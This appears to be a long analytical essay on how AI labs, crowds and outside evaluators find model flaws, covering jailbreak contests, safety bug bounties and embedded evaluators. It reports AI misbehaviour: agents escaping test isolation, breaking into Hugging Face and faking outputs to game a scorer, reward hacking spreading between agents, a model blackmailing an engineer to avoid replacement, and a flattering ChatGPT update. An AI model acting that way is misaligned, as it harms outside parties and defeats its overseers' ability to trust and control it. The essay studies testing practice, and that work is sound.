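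A crowd that practises on weak models won't be much help to a lab with a strong one. Most of a contest's successful attacks are on weak models, because those are the easiest to break. Only 44 of the 2,679 selected attacks were on Opus, and they may have been more useful to the other companies than the hundreds from each of the weakest models.

The counts have another weakness. Many attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the same model they had originally worked against. A recorded success may therefore be an attack that works every time or one that worked once in 20 tries, and a contest with 270,000 attempts is too large to test each one repeatedly.

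### Experts, crowds and programs on the same target

Britain's AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its own experts take to defeat them. In December 2025 it reported that they took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in a model released six months later. They had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested.

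It is unfair to the crowd to compare the experts' seven hours with the 3,700 hours spent on Anthropic's public challenge, which is about 500 times as long. The two groups attacked different systems, and Anthropic's figure includes the time of everyone who failed, whereas the Institute counts only the time its experts needed. The hours of the one winning team would be a fairer comparison. Expert time is still a good measure of how hard an attack has become, and a rise from 10 minutes to seven hours would put off many casual attackers. But expert time doesn't measure how many other jailbreaks the same model has.

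*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, comes closer to a fair comparison of human and automated attacks. The researchers tested 12 published defences, most of which had been reported to stop almost all attacks. They attacked some with programs that kept adjusting their approach, and more than 500 people attacked others in an online contest. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

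People and programs both attacked two of these defences. A standard set of fixed test attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, so a lab that relied on it would have concluded that it had almost nothing to fix. A search program got past both defences more than 95% of the time, and the contest entrants recorded 265 successes against one and 178 against the other. People succeeded in every scenario in the contest, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

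Nasr and colleagues wrote that expert humans still routinely beat automated attacks. OpenAI has since reported the opposite for GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack its other models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

The two results may be compatible. A crowd of 500 succeeds in a scenario if any one of its members does. If 13% was one person's chance of success, and people's efforts were independent, 13 people together would match GPT-Red's 84%. If 13% was a whole team's combined result, GPT-Red did far better. Either way, the comparison covers only scenarios that OpenAI had already written down.

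### What the success counts leave out

In the planted-instruction contest, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts. If this measured coverage, it would be alarming, because it would mean that hundreds of thousands of attempts had not noticeably reduced the number of flaws left to find. The HackerOne programmes, by contrast, slowed down within weeks.

The organisers counted successful attacks rather than distinct flaws. They excluded an attack only if its text was identical to an earlier one against the same model and target, so an entrant could change a few words, succeed again and add one to the total. The companies also weren't repairing their models during the contest. Under those conditions, a straight-line rise in the total shows that attacks kept working at about the same rate, and the line would look much the same whether the model had five flaws or 5,000.

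Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical successes, all from one person, that covered 21 targets and nine models. A program sorted the strategies in entrants' submissions by similarity into almost 1,000 groups, which the researchers then reduced to 27. Depending on the definition of a flaw, the contest's 8,648 successes might represent thousands of flaws or a couple of dozen. If organisers also published how many strategies only one entrant had used, anyone could apply the Good–Turing estimate to the strategies.

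Prize rules could encourage more variety. In the 2025 agent contest, most of the money went to people who broke listed targets often, quickly or first. But Gray Swan also set aside $10,000 (about 6% of the prize fund) for over-refusals, cases where a model turns down a harmless request. It accepted only over-refusals that were meaningfully different from one another, even across models, so entrants had to keep looking for new ones. The organisers had still chosen the type of failure in advance.

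*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists discovering new risks and testing existing safeguards as separate purposes of outside testing. Nearly all the contests described here tested existing safeguards. As an example of discovering a new risk, OpenAI mentions red-teamers testing GPT-4o's voice feature who noticed that it sometimes began imitating the user's voice without being asked. A contest could have offered a prize for finding this behavior only if someone had already thought of it.

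## Which AI failures did in-house testing miss, and why?

Most of the contests in the previous section tested for failures the organisers had already thought of. Labs and outside researchers have also published accounts of failures that no test was designed to find, and of one that staff expected but didn't prevent.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

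OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company tested the update. It generally did well on automated tests of maths, coding, personality and overall usefulness. The safety tests mostly looked for harm by malicious users. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots.

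OpenAI's experts also spent time talking to the model, in what the company informally calls a "vibe check". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the model's good numbers than to this vague unease, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI completed the release by Friday, 25 April. It watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

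OpenAI thinks the fault came from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the part of the training that had limited sycophancy. Such combinations are hard to test because ten changes can be combined in more than a thousand ways, and testing each change separately covers only ten of them.

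Running the trial with ten times as many users wouldn't have helped either, because it would only have shown more precisely that people enjoy being agreed with.

OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy. It also promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the numbers look good, to give its experts' impressions more weight, and to let some volunteers try certain updates early.

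### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It ran many copies of them as agents, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, and tried to keep them off the internet. The agents got onto the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

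OpenAI let three outsiders spend six days at the company studying what the agents had done (beSpacific, 2026). Two came from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The Redwood researcher's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had left messages for one another on an improvised message board. Within four hours they had found a cheat that worked across the whole test. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would disqualify them for using it, so they put days of work into making their cheating look legitimate.

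About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. More than 7% of the transcripts investigators examined contained output that agents had deliberately faked. The fakes were easy to spot and seldom seemed meant to deceive people, but a tester who relies on such transcripts can no longer assume they are accurate.

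The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The warnings had begun in May. The dates in this table come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
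|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Let the work continue |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents in the same kind of test | Decided that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline and blocked the route the agents had used |
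| 7 July | | Resumed the tests |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool raised another alert | Stopped the tests |
| 20 July | Stolen passwords and keys matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced | Told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |

Hugging Face found the intruders before OpenAI did. Its security team and AI agents detected and stopped the activity on its systems, as OpenAI acknowledged in July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether the intruders had taken any of its data. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of its connection to the break-in only when it contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials.

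OpenAI blames a rare combination of circumstances. Some of the tasks were impossible, the models kept working on problems for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assigned goal. OpenAI's training had also sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. In early July, the leaders in charge of incident response didn't grasp that the message board existed or why it mattered, though other employees had seen it in May.

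During these tests, OpenAI was not running the monitoring it uses on its public products. When the company later ran one of those monitoring systems over records of the incident, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. In another check, the models were over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure when they had ChatGPT's usual instructions and tools. But OpenAI is the only source for these explanations of what failed, because its agreement with the outside investigators excluded its safeguards and its response.

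Outsiders had anticipated this kind of failure, though not its details. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR warned that labs' safety policies concentrated on tests before release. It argued that such tests do nothing to catch models that misbehave during training or internal use, and recommended testing models earlier and monitoring them better inside the labs.

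OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. It also cut its test agents' network access, began reading more of their written reasoning for signs of trouble, and began handling incidents through one central process.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A few months later, Vaid, an outside researcher at Harvard Business School, tested how agents affect one another's behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to write programs, but one of the tests that checked their code was faulty and rejected correct code. The instructions forbade tricking the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

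When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then let agents see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of agents whose record contained only honest work.

A lab that ran 1,000 tests with one agent at a time would typically estimate a cheating rate between 5% and 9%. Running 100,000 tests would make the estimate much more precise, but it would still be far below 94%. Adding testers would help only if one of them thought of letting the agents see one another's work.

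Small changes to the instructions also had a large effect. When Vaid told single agents that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that statement, only 4 of 68 agents cheated, even though they were in teams. A tester who happened to leave it out would think far better of the model.

In one experiment, cheating spread among AI agents even though an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, 59 cheated anyway. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced that to 12, and a second reduced it to 2.

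Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

In most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. How far cheating spread also varied by problem. In his networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next.

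Even so, the experiments cast doubt on OpenAI's description of the Hugging Face attack as an outlier. Vaid's agents also had a test they couldn't honestly pass and a way to see what others were doing, and those two conditions were enough to make cheating the norm in many of his teams. Breaking into another company is a much bigger step than tricking a faulty test and may well be rare, but cheating on a test like this is a first step towards it and is probably not rare.

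### Insecure code and a hostile chatbot

In February 2025, a group of outside researchers, Betley, Evans and colleagues, published *Emergent Misalignment*, which reports a strange finding they made by accident. They further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, all of them programming, in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and never told the user about them.

The retrained model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also became hostile in conversations unrelated to programming. It recommended dangerous actions and said that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The hostility did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

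By then, OpenAI had let customers retrain GPT-4o in this way for about six months, and it could easily have run the same experiment itself. But its testers had no obvious reason to ask a programming model for its views on humanity. Experts the researchers surveyed before publication failed to predict the result.

Once the finding was public, OpenAI's researchers could study it in ways the outsiders could not. They examined the internal activity of retrained models and found a pattern associated with a "toxic persona", which might serve as an early warning. They also found that a little further training on good examples largely undid the damage.

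### Problems that staff found first

Lab staff have also found surprising behaviour before anyone else. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4, released with the model in May 2025, describes one of the company's own tests. The model played an assistant at an invented company and read emails showing that a newer model would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values. Anthropic then tried similar scenarios on other companies' models and found blackmail there too.

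In autumn 2026, OpenAI's testers found safety problems. The News International reports that the company cancelled its latest model because of them, while KFBK News Radio's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) says the release was delayed. OpenAI also stopped training its most advanced models.

Labs have probably had many more successes like these that nobody outside has heard about. A company that catches and fixes a flaw has little reason to announce it. Suppose one lab catches 95 of its model's 100 serious flaws and another catches 5 out of 10. If neither publishes what it caught, both will have five known failures, although the first lab is far better at finding flaws.

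The public record leaves out many failures too. OpenAI didn't disclose its warnings from May and June until August, when it was explaining a break-in. Anthropic and Meta said only in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants all of those companies to log such incidents systematically. With complete logs, outsiders could begin to compare what staff catch with what they miss. At present, the famous failures are a very unrepresentative sample for judging in-house testing.

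### Would more staff have caught them?

All four missed failures were common under conditions that the tests had left out, and none took millions of trials to find. The flattery was obvious after a weekend of ordinary use, and the retrained GPT-4o gave hostile answers to about one in five selected questions. People seldom investigate truly rare failures, like the wrong dose of fever medicine, so their absence from the list doesn't show that labs catch them. A bigger team would catch more rare failures, at the slow rate calculated earlier.

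The Hugging Face attack is the strongest argument for more staff. OpenAI had the information it needed by 27 June, two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face. An extra investigator could have spent those two weeks reading the agents' messages to one another. But the people on call did investigate the alert and decided the test could continue. More people with the same view of the danger might have done the same. The team that had seen the message board in May also needed a way to reach the people in charge, which doesn't get easier as a company grows.

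To catch the flattery in its update, OpenAI needed one person to turn its expert testers' sense that the model was "slightly off" into a test. It already had researchers working on related subjects. In its account, OpenAI says it trusted good numbers too much and doesn't mention a deadline. But David Robinson, who used to oversee its launch reports, thinks the company moves from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. An extra week might have given someone time to work out what the testers were sensing.

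Vaid's result required a different kind of test, which one researcher could design and a lab with 20 testers could run. Even a lab with 2,000 testers could easily have missed the result if they all tested agents one at a time in fresh sessions. Session length also matters. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39% cheated. Testers who start a new session for every task would therefore miss most of this effect.

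Of the four failures, emergent misalignment seems the hardest for any staff to find on purpose. A larger team would run more unusual experiments and might find such failures by accident more often. The same is true of a few hundred graduate students with permission to retrain the model, and they would probably try a wider range of unusual ideas.

Extra staff also can't fully solve the problem of models that behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

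### Release as a way of testing

OpenAI replies that testing will never find everything, so a lab should release its models gradually and learn from how people use them, an approach it calls iterative deployment. The blogger thezvi quotes the company's reasoning in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. OpenAI once expected a sudden leap to powerful AI, and it held back an early model, GPT-2, for fear of misuse. Now it expects a series of steadily more useful systems. If that is right, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and gradual release gives society time to adapt.

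Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history in this statement. According to Fortune (2025), he thought it favored releasing a model unless there was indisputable evidence of immediate danger.

The flattering update partly supports OpenAI's case for gradual release. Millions of people noticed within days what the tests had missed, and the company could restore the old version. OpenAI itself wrote that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems such as changes in tone. But gradual release can reveal only what a lab measures or what users complain about. The trial with a small number of users was also a gradual release, and it made matters worse because its good results persuaded the company to go ahead.

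The harm a missed flaw does before it is repaired is roughly the number of people hurt each day, multiplied by the days until the repair and by the harm to each person. The flattering update reached a huge number of people for about five days, and for most of them the harm was presumably mild. The wrong dose of fever medicine would hurt very few people a day, but nobody may ever report it, so the error could continue indefinitely. A single user with working weapon instructions could do more harm than the flattering update did in total, and withdrawing the model would not take the instructions back.

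According to Bot Mutiny, Robinson objects that this approach is bound to fail periodically, with larger failures as the systems become more capable. He doesn't blame his former colleagues. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him describing them as smart and hard-working.

He thinks they lack a certain kind of experience. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay, reports that as far as he knew, none of the colleagues he had met had helped to keep aircraft flying safely, run a nuclear reactor or keep a financial system stable. The account also describes another failure, which happened after OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards in response to the Hugging Face attack. A monitoring system raised the alarm but did not stop the model, and someone ended the training run by hand two and a half hours later.

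The two OpenAI cases fit Robinson's claim that failures are growing. In 2025 a chatbot flattered people, and in 2026 a large group of agents broke into another company. But both are famous because they were unusual, and two cases can't establish a trend. Aviation, one of his models for AI, also became safe partly by learning from crashes. But airliners have backup systems so that one mistake rarely brings a plane down, and Robinson wants AI labs to have the same. He also wants them to develop a science of making models choose safely when nobody is watching, before they build much more capable ones.

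The Hugging Face attack shows another limit of gradual release. An internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack, so the harm reached outsiders before any of them could have used the model and reported a problem. Slower releases alone would not have prevented this, nor would more tests before launch. Robinson concluded that the push for safety would have to come from outside the companies.

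## What are outside researchers allowed, and paid, to look for?

Anyone with an account can look for flaws in ChatGPT, but OpenAI decides which flaws it will pay for and what testers may do to find them. Other labs set their own terms. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a few outside evaluators work in their offices, where they can see far more than someone testing for a bounty can.

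### The standing bounties

On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could hurt people but don't count as ordinary security vulnerabilities. Much of the program concerns AI agents. For example, a researcher can earn a reward by showing that text hidden in a web page makes someone else's agent send that person's private emails to a stranger. OpenAI also pays for reports of leaks of its confidential information and of ways to get around an account ban.

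Jailbreaks are out of scope, so OpenAI doesn't want reports of tricks that make a model swear or repeat information anyone could find with a search engine. It runs private programmes for more dangerous jailbreaks. In July, it turned a temporary biology programme into an ongoing one and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026, *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those it accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement.

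Anthropic pays for much the same thing. In May 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of classifiers it had not yet released (Anthropic, 2025). It kept the programme invitation-only so it could respond to reports quickly, and opened a successor later that month. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the top reward at $35,000 in Anthropic's current programme and $20,000 in Google's. The table takes both companies' terms from that essay.

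| Programme | Pays for | Excludes | Top reward | Who may enter | Secrecy terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of company secrets, ways round account controls | Jailbreaks | Not in the announcement | Anyone may apply | None in the announcement |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on a fixed biology challenge | Everything else | $50,000 | Applicants whom OpenAI selects | Non-disclosure agreement |
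| Anthropic's jailbreak bounty | Universal jailbreaks on fixed biology questions | Everything else | $35,000 | Invited or accepted people with relevant experience | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Google's AI bounty | Harmful actions by agents, leaks of private data, theft of a model | Jailbreaks that produce forbidden content; hallucinations | $20,000 | Anyone | None in the essay |

None of these programmes clearly covers the wrong dose of fever medicine. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a discrete fix. The dosing error leads directly to harm but may not have a discrete fix, because the likely remedy is more training. Google would probably class the wrong dose as a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact.

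The companies have good reason not to pay for every false statement. If one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily answers contained an error, and users claimed $250 for one in 1,000 of those errors, OpenAI would owe $625,000 a day. It could afford to reward only a much narrower class of errors, such as medical errors that could kill someone. Even the essay, which argues for wider bounties, proposes excluding hallucinations until they are so rare that the companies' own tests no longer find new ones.

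The labs could miss some good testers by limiting who may enter. Gray Swan's best early competitor was a lawyer from Melbourne, and a form asking for his affiliation and experience might well have kept him out of a biology programme. The essay suggests letting newcomers prove themselves in a test environment with no sensitive information, where a language model could grade their attempts.

Large rewards will mostly attract people who already know they are good at finding jailbreaks. Anthropic's public challenge produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. At that rate, a $50,000 reward pays less than $14 per hour of searching. An expert who needs seven hours, as the AI Security Institute's testers did with one model, would earn about $7,000 an hour.

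### Failures that happen once in 1,000 runs

OpenAI's announcement also requires attacks that hijack someone's agent or steal data through it to work at least half the time.

Suppose hidden text on a web page hijacks one in every 1,000 agents that read it. If agents read the text 100,000 times a day, it hijacks about 100 of them daily, yet under this rule the researcher who discovers it earns nothing. An attack that works 60% of the time would qualify, even if it reached only 50 agents a day and hijacked 30. The attacker loses very little when his text fails, so he can put it on thousands of pages and wait.

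Some rare failures can still meet a 50% rule. The dosing error is rare because few parents write in that language and give the weight in pounds. If the model makes the mistake whenever they do, a tester who knows the right question can reproduce it every time. The rule excludes failures that seldom happen even when someone repeats the same request, as Jones and colleagues found with many attempted jailbreaks.

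OpenAI gives no reason for its threshold, but a likely one is the time it takes to check reports. An engineer who wants a 95% chance of seeing a failure herself needs five runs if it happens half the time, and about 3,000 if it happens once in 1,000. At three minutes a run, five runs take 15 minutes and 3,000 take 150 hours. After fixing the rarer failure, she needs another 3,000 runs without a failure to be reasonably sure the fix worked.

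Many reports of rare failures would also be flukes. An agent might do something harmful in one run out of 100,000, whatever the user types. If 10,000 hunters each try 100 prompts of their own, about ten will see a failure and believe that their prompt caused it. An engineer who studied those prompts would find nothing in them to fix, although the agent's overall failure rate would still deserve attention.

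But programs can do most of this checking overnight, and a lab could reduce the number of runs with a method like that of Angell and colleagues, which requires access to a model's internals, though an agent's long task is harder to analyse than the single answers they studied. A 50% threshold still leaves the hardest part of the proof to outside researchers, who have the least access.

OpenAI may be more flexible in practice. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, the programme states on its page that it accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits" with serious effects, provided the researcher can show that the result wasn't a fluke. A researcher who saw three failures in 5,000 runs could say with 95% confidence that the true rate was between one in 8,000 and one in 570. At three minutes a run, her tests would take 250 hours, so a $250 reward would work out to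 $1 an hour.

The essay proposes a much lower threshold, perhaps a single case, because a terrorist needs a jailbreak to work only once. That argument is good when the failure is giving out weapon instructions, since one answer could do lasting damage, but much weaker when an agent deletes the wrong calendar entry once in 1,000 runs.

### Six rewards

According to the essay, OpenAI's safety programme had paid only six rewards, and the average reward over the latest three months was $250. That is also the minimum, so every reward in those months must have been $250.

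The essay gives July 2025 as the programme's start date, eight months before OpenAI announced it. OpenAI may have run it quietly at first, or the date may be wrong. The essay also applies the 50% rule to every kind of report, but OpenAI's announcement applies it only to reports of hijacked agents and stolen data.

The essay still gives the biology reward as $25,000, so it probably dates from before the July 2026 increase. If so, the six rewards cover either most of a year or at most about three and a half months, depending on the start date. Either rate would be slow compared with Google's long-running bounty programme, which covers far more products but brought in about 37 vulnerabilities a month even before it raised its rewards.

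The essay's preferred explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. Its other possible explanations are that too few people know about the bounty, or that OpenAI reads its rules narrowly to save money. Gray Swan's contests are evidence against the first explanation, since entrants made every agent they attacked misbehave. However, a finished product may have filters that some of the contest versions lacked.

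OpenAI could make this much clearer by publishing how many reports it received and why it rejected the ones it did. The essay recommends publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports, partly so that bounty hunters don't spend weeks on something ineligible, and linking to the bounty in the chatbot itself. It also recommends that labs study how much their safety bounties help, and acknowledges that they may hardly help at all.

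### Standard reports, safe harbour and a shared centre

An outside researcher who wants to run 5,000 tests needs software to send them. A company's terms of service may prohibit "automatic data collection", which, read broadly, would cover those tests. Longpre and Appel warn that such terms deter people from looking for flaws at all. The warning appears in their summary of *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper they wrote with 32 others, including people from Google, Microsoft and several universities.

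The paper recommends that companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith. Each company would publish rules of engagement for testers and commit not to take legal action without evidence that a researcher had broken them. With clear rules, a company could still act against someone who stole other users' data and then claimed to be doing research. A promise that covered only lawsuits would not stop the company from closing the hunter's account, which is a more likely response to 5,000 strange requests.

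Longpre and Appel also want a standard form for reporting flaws. A nurse who notices the wrong dose may now find only a general email address. On the form, she would name the system, describe the error and explain how to reproduce it, and tags would help the company decide how urgent it was. She could send the report anonymously and still discuss it with the company while engineers worked on a fix.

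Such a form includes a question about how often the failure occurs, but the nurse wouldn't have to show that it occurs half the time. If five nurses in different hospitals sent similar reports, the company would see a pattern that none of them could have shown alone. It would also have the data for a Good–Turing estimate. A company that throws away every report it can't reproduce loses many of the one-off reports that the estimate depends on.

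Bounties under this plan would cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security, so the nurse might even get paid.

Her report could matter to several developers, because similar models often share flaws. The paper therefore proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to every company affected, including those that build apps on someone else's model, and to government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. For a sensitive flaw, such as a way to get weapon instructions, the center would set the delay and help settle requests for more time. It would also need excellent security, because its large collection of unrepaired flaws would attract thieves.

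Companies have since adopted parts of this. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers more than security flaws, but it doesn't cover ordinary wrong answers. Since May 2025, Anthropic has accepted reports from people who come across universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on social media or forums. Neither company's bounty announcements describe a way to warn other developers, and a participant who has signed a non-disclosure agreement presumably can't warn them herself.

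### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to document the results. Their own staff can do all of this. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for these models, published in 2025, also agree to bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories can skip the independent evaluation if the model is no riskier than one that has already gone through a full assessment, or if they search and find nobody qualified.

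Signatories also agree to give some outside researchers free access after release, and not to retaliate against those who follow the rules on testing and disclosure. This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and Appel want. But signing is voluntary, and the code concentrates on large-scale dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, so it would do little for a nurse who wanted to test an AI system's advice on doses of children's medicine.

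Much other outside testing depends on the companies' goodwill. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies pledged in the accord to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge still leaves a company considerable choice about which evaluators it works with and which models they test.

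### Evaluators inside the labs

Until recently, outside evaluators usually saw a finished model shortly before its release. Some had more than 20 working days with it, some less than a week, and some had no access until the public did. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model. For example, an outsider who can only question the model can't tell whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use it.

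In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. Anthropic calls this access "employee-like". It wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It also thinks evaluators should not hold shares in the companies they evaluate. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

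METR can publish its conclusions and Anthropic can't veto them, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But Anthropic can remove confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could have helped other AI developers move faster.

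METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have interpreted it differently, and nobody outside the two organisations can check METR's interpretation.

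In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI also published principles for their work that month, which are summarised in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the evaluators publish it. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

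Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether OpenAI would notice, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That is about 500 working days, somewhat fewer than the 20 testers in the invented lab had before a single launch.

METR's project comes closest to a search for unknown flaws. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results), including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR will choose what to look for within the agreed limits.

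If OpenAI and METR each kept a list of the failures they found in that run, they could use capture–recapture to estimate how many both had missed. But METR will have OpenAI's monitoring records, which could lead it to many of the same failures and make the estimate too low.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating, and will take no payment. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A review of this kind might have noticed in April 2025 that OpenAI had no release test for flattery.

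The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public would not see findings about a model like the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability and will study what happens inside models during training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. This looks a lot like contract work to Mowshowitz. He is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose four credible partners, but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

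Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read the company's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. An evaluator who read Slack might have told the leaders handling the Hugging Face incident about the agents' message board, which other employees already knew about.

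OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. But the AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, that evaluators can use to report the conditions they worked under, and Transluce plans to follow it.

Olson's rough count puts 373 safety staff in the labs already. Apollo's team at OpenAI and METR's at Anthropic add 12 people, or about 3%. A dozen people can't search for all the rare failures themselves, and none of their announced projects is likely to involve a question about a baby's fever. They will improve coverage mainly by checking the tests and claims of the labs' own safety staff.

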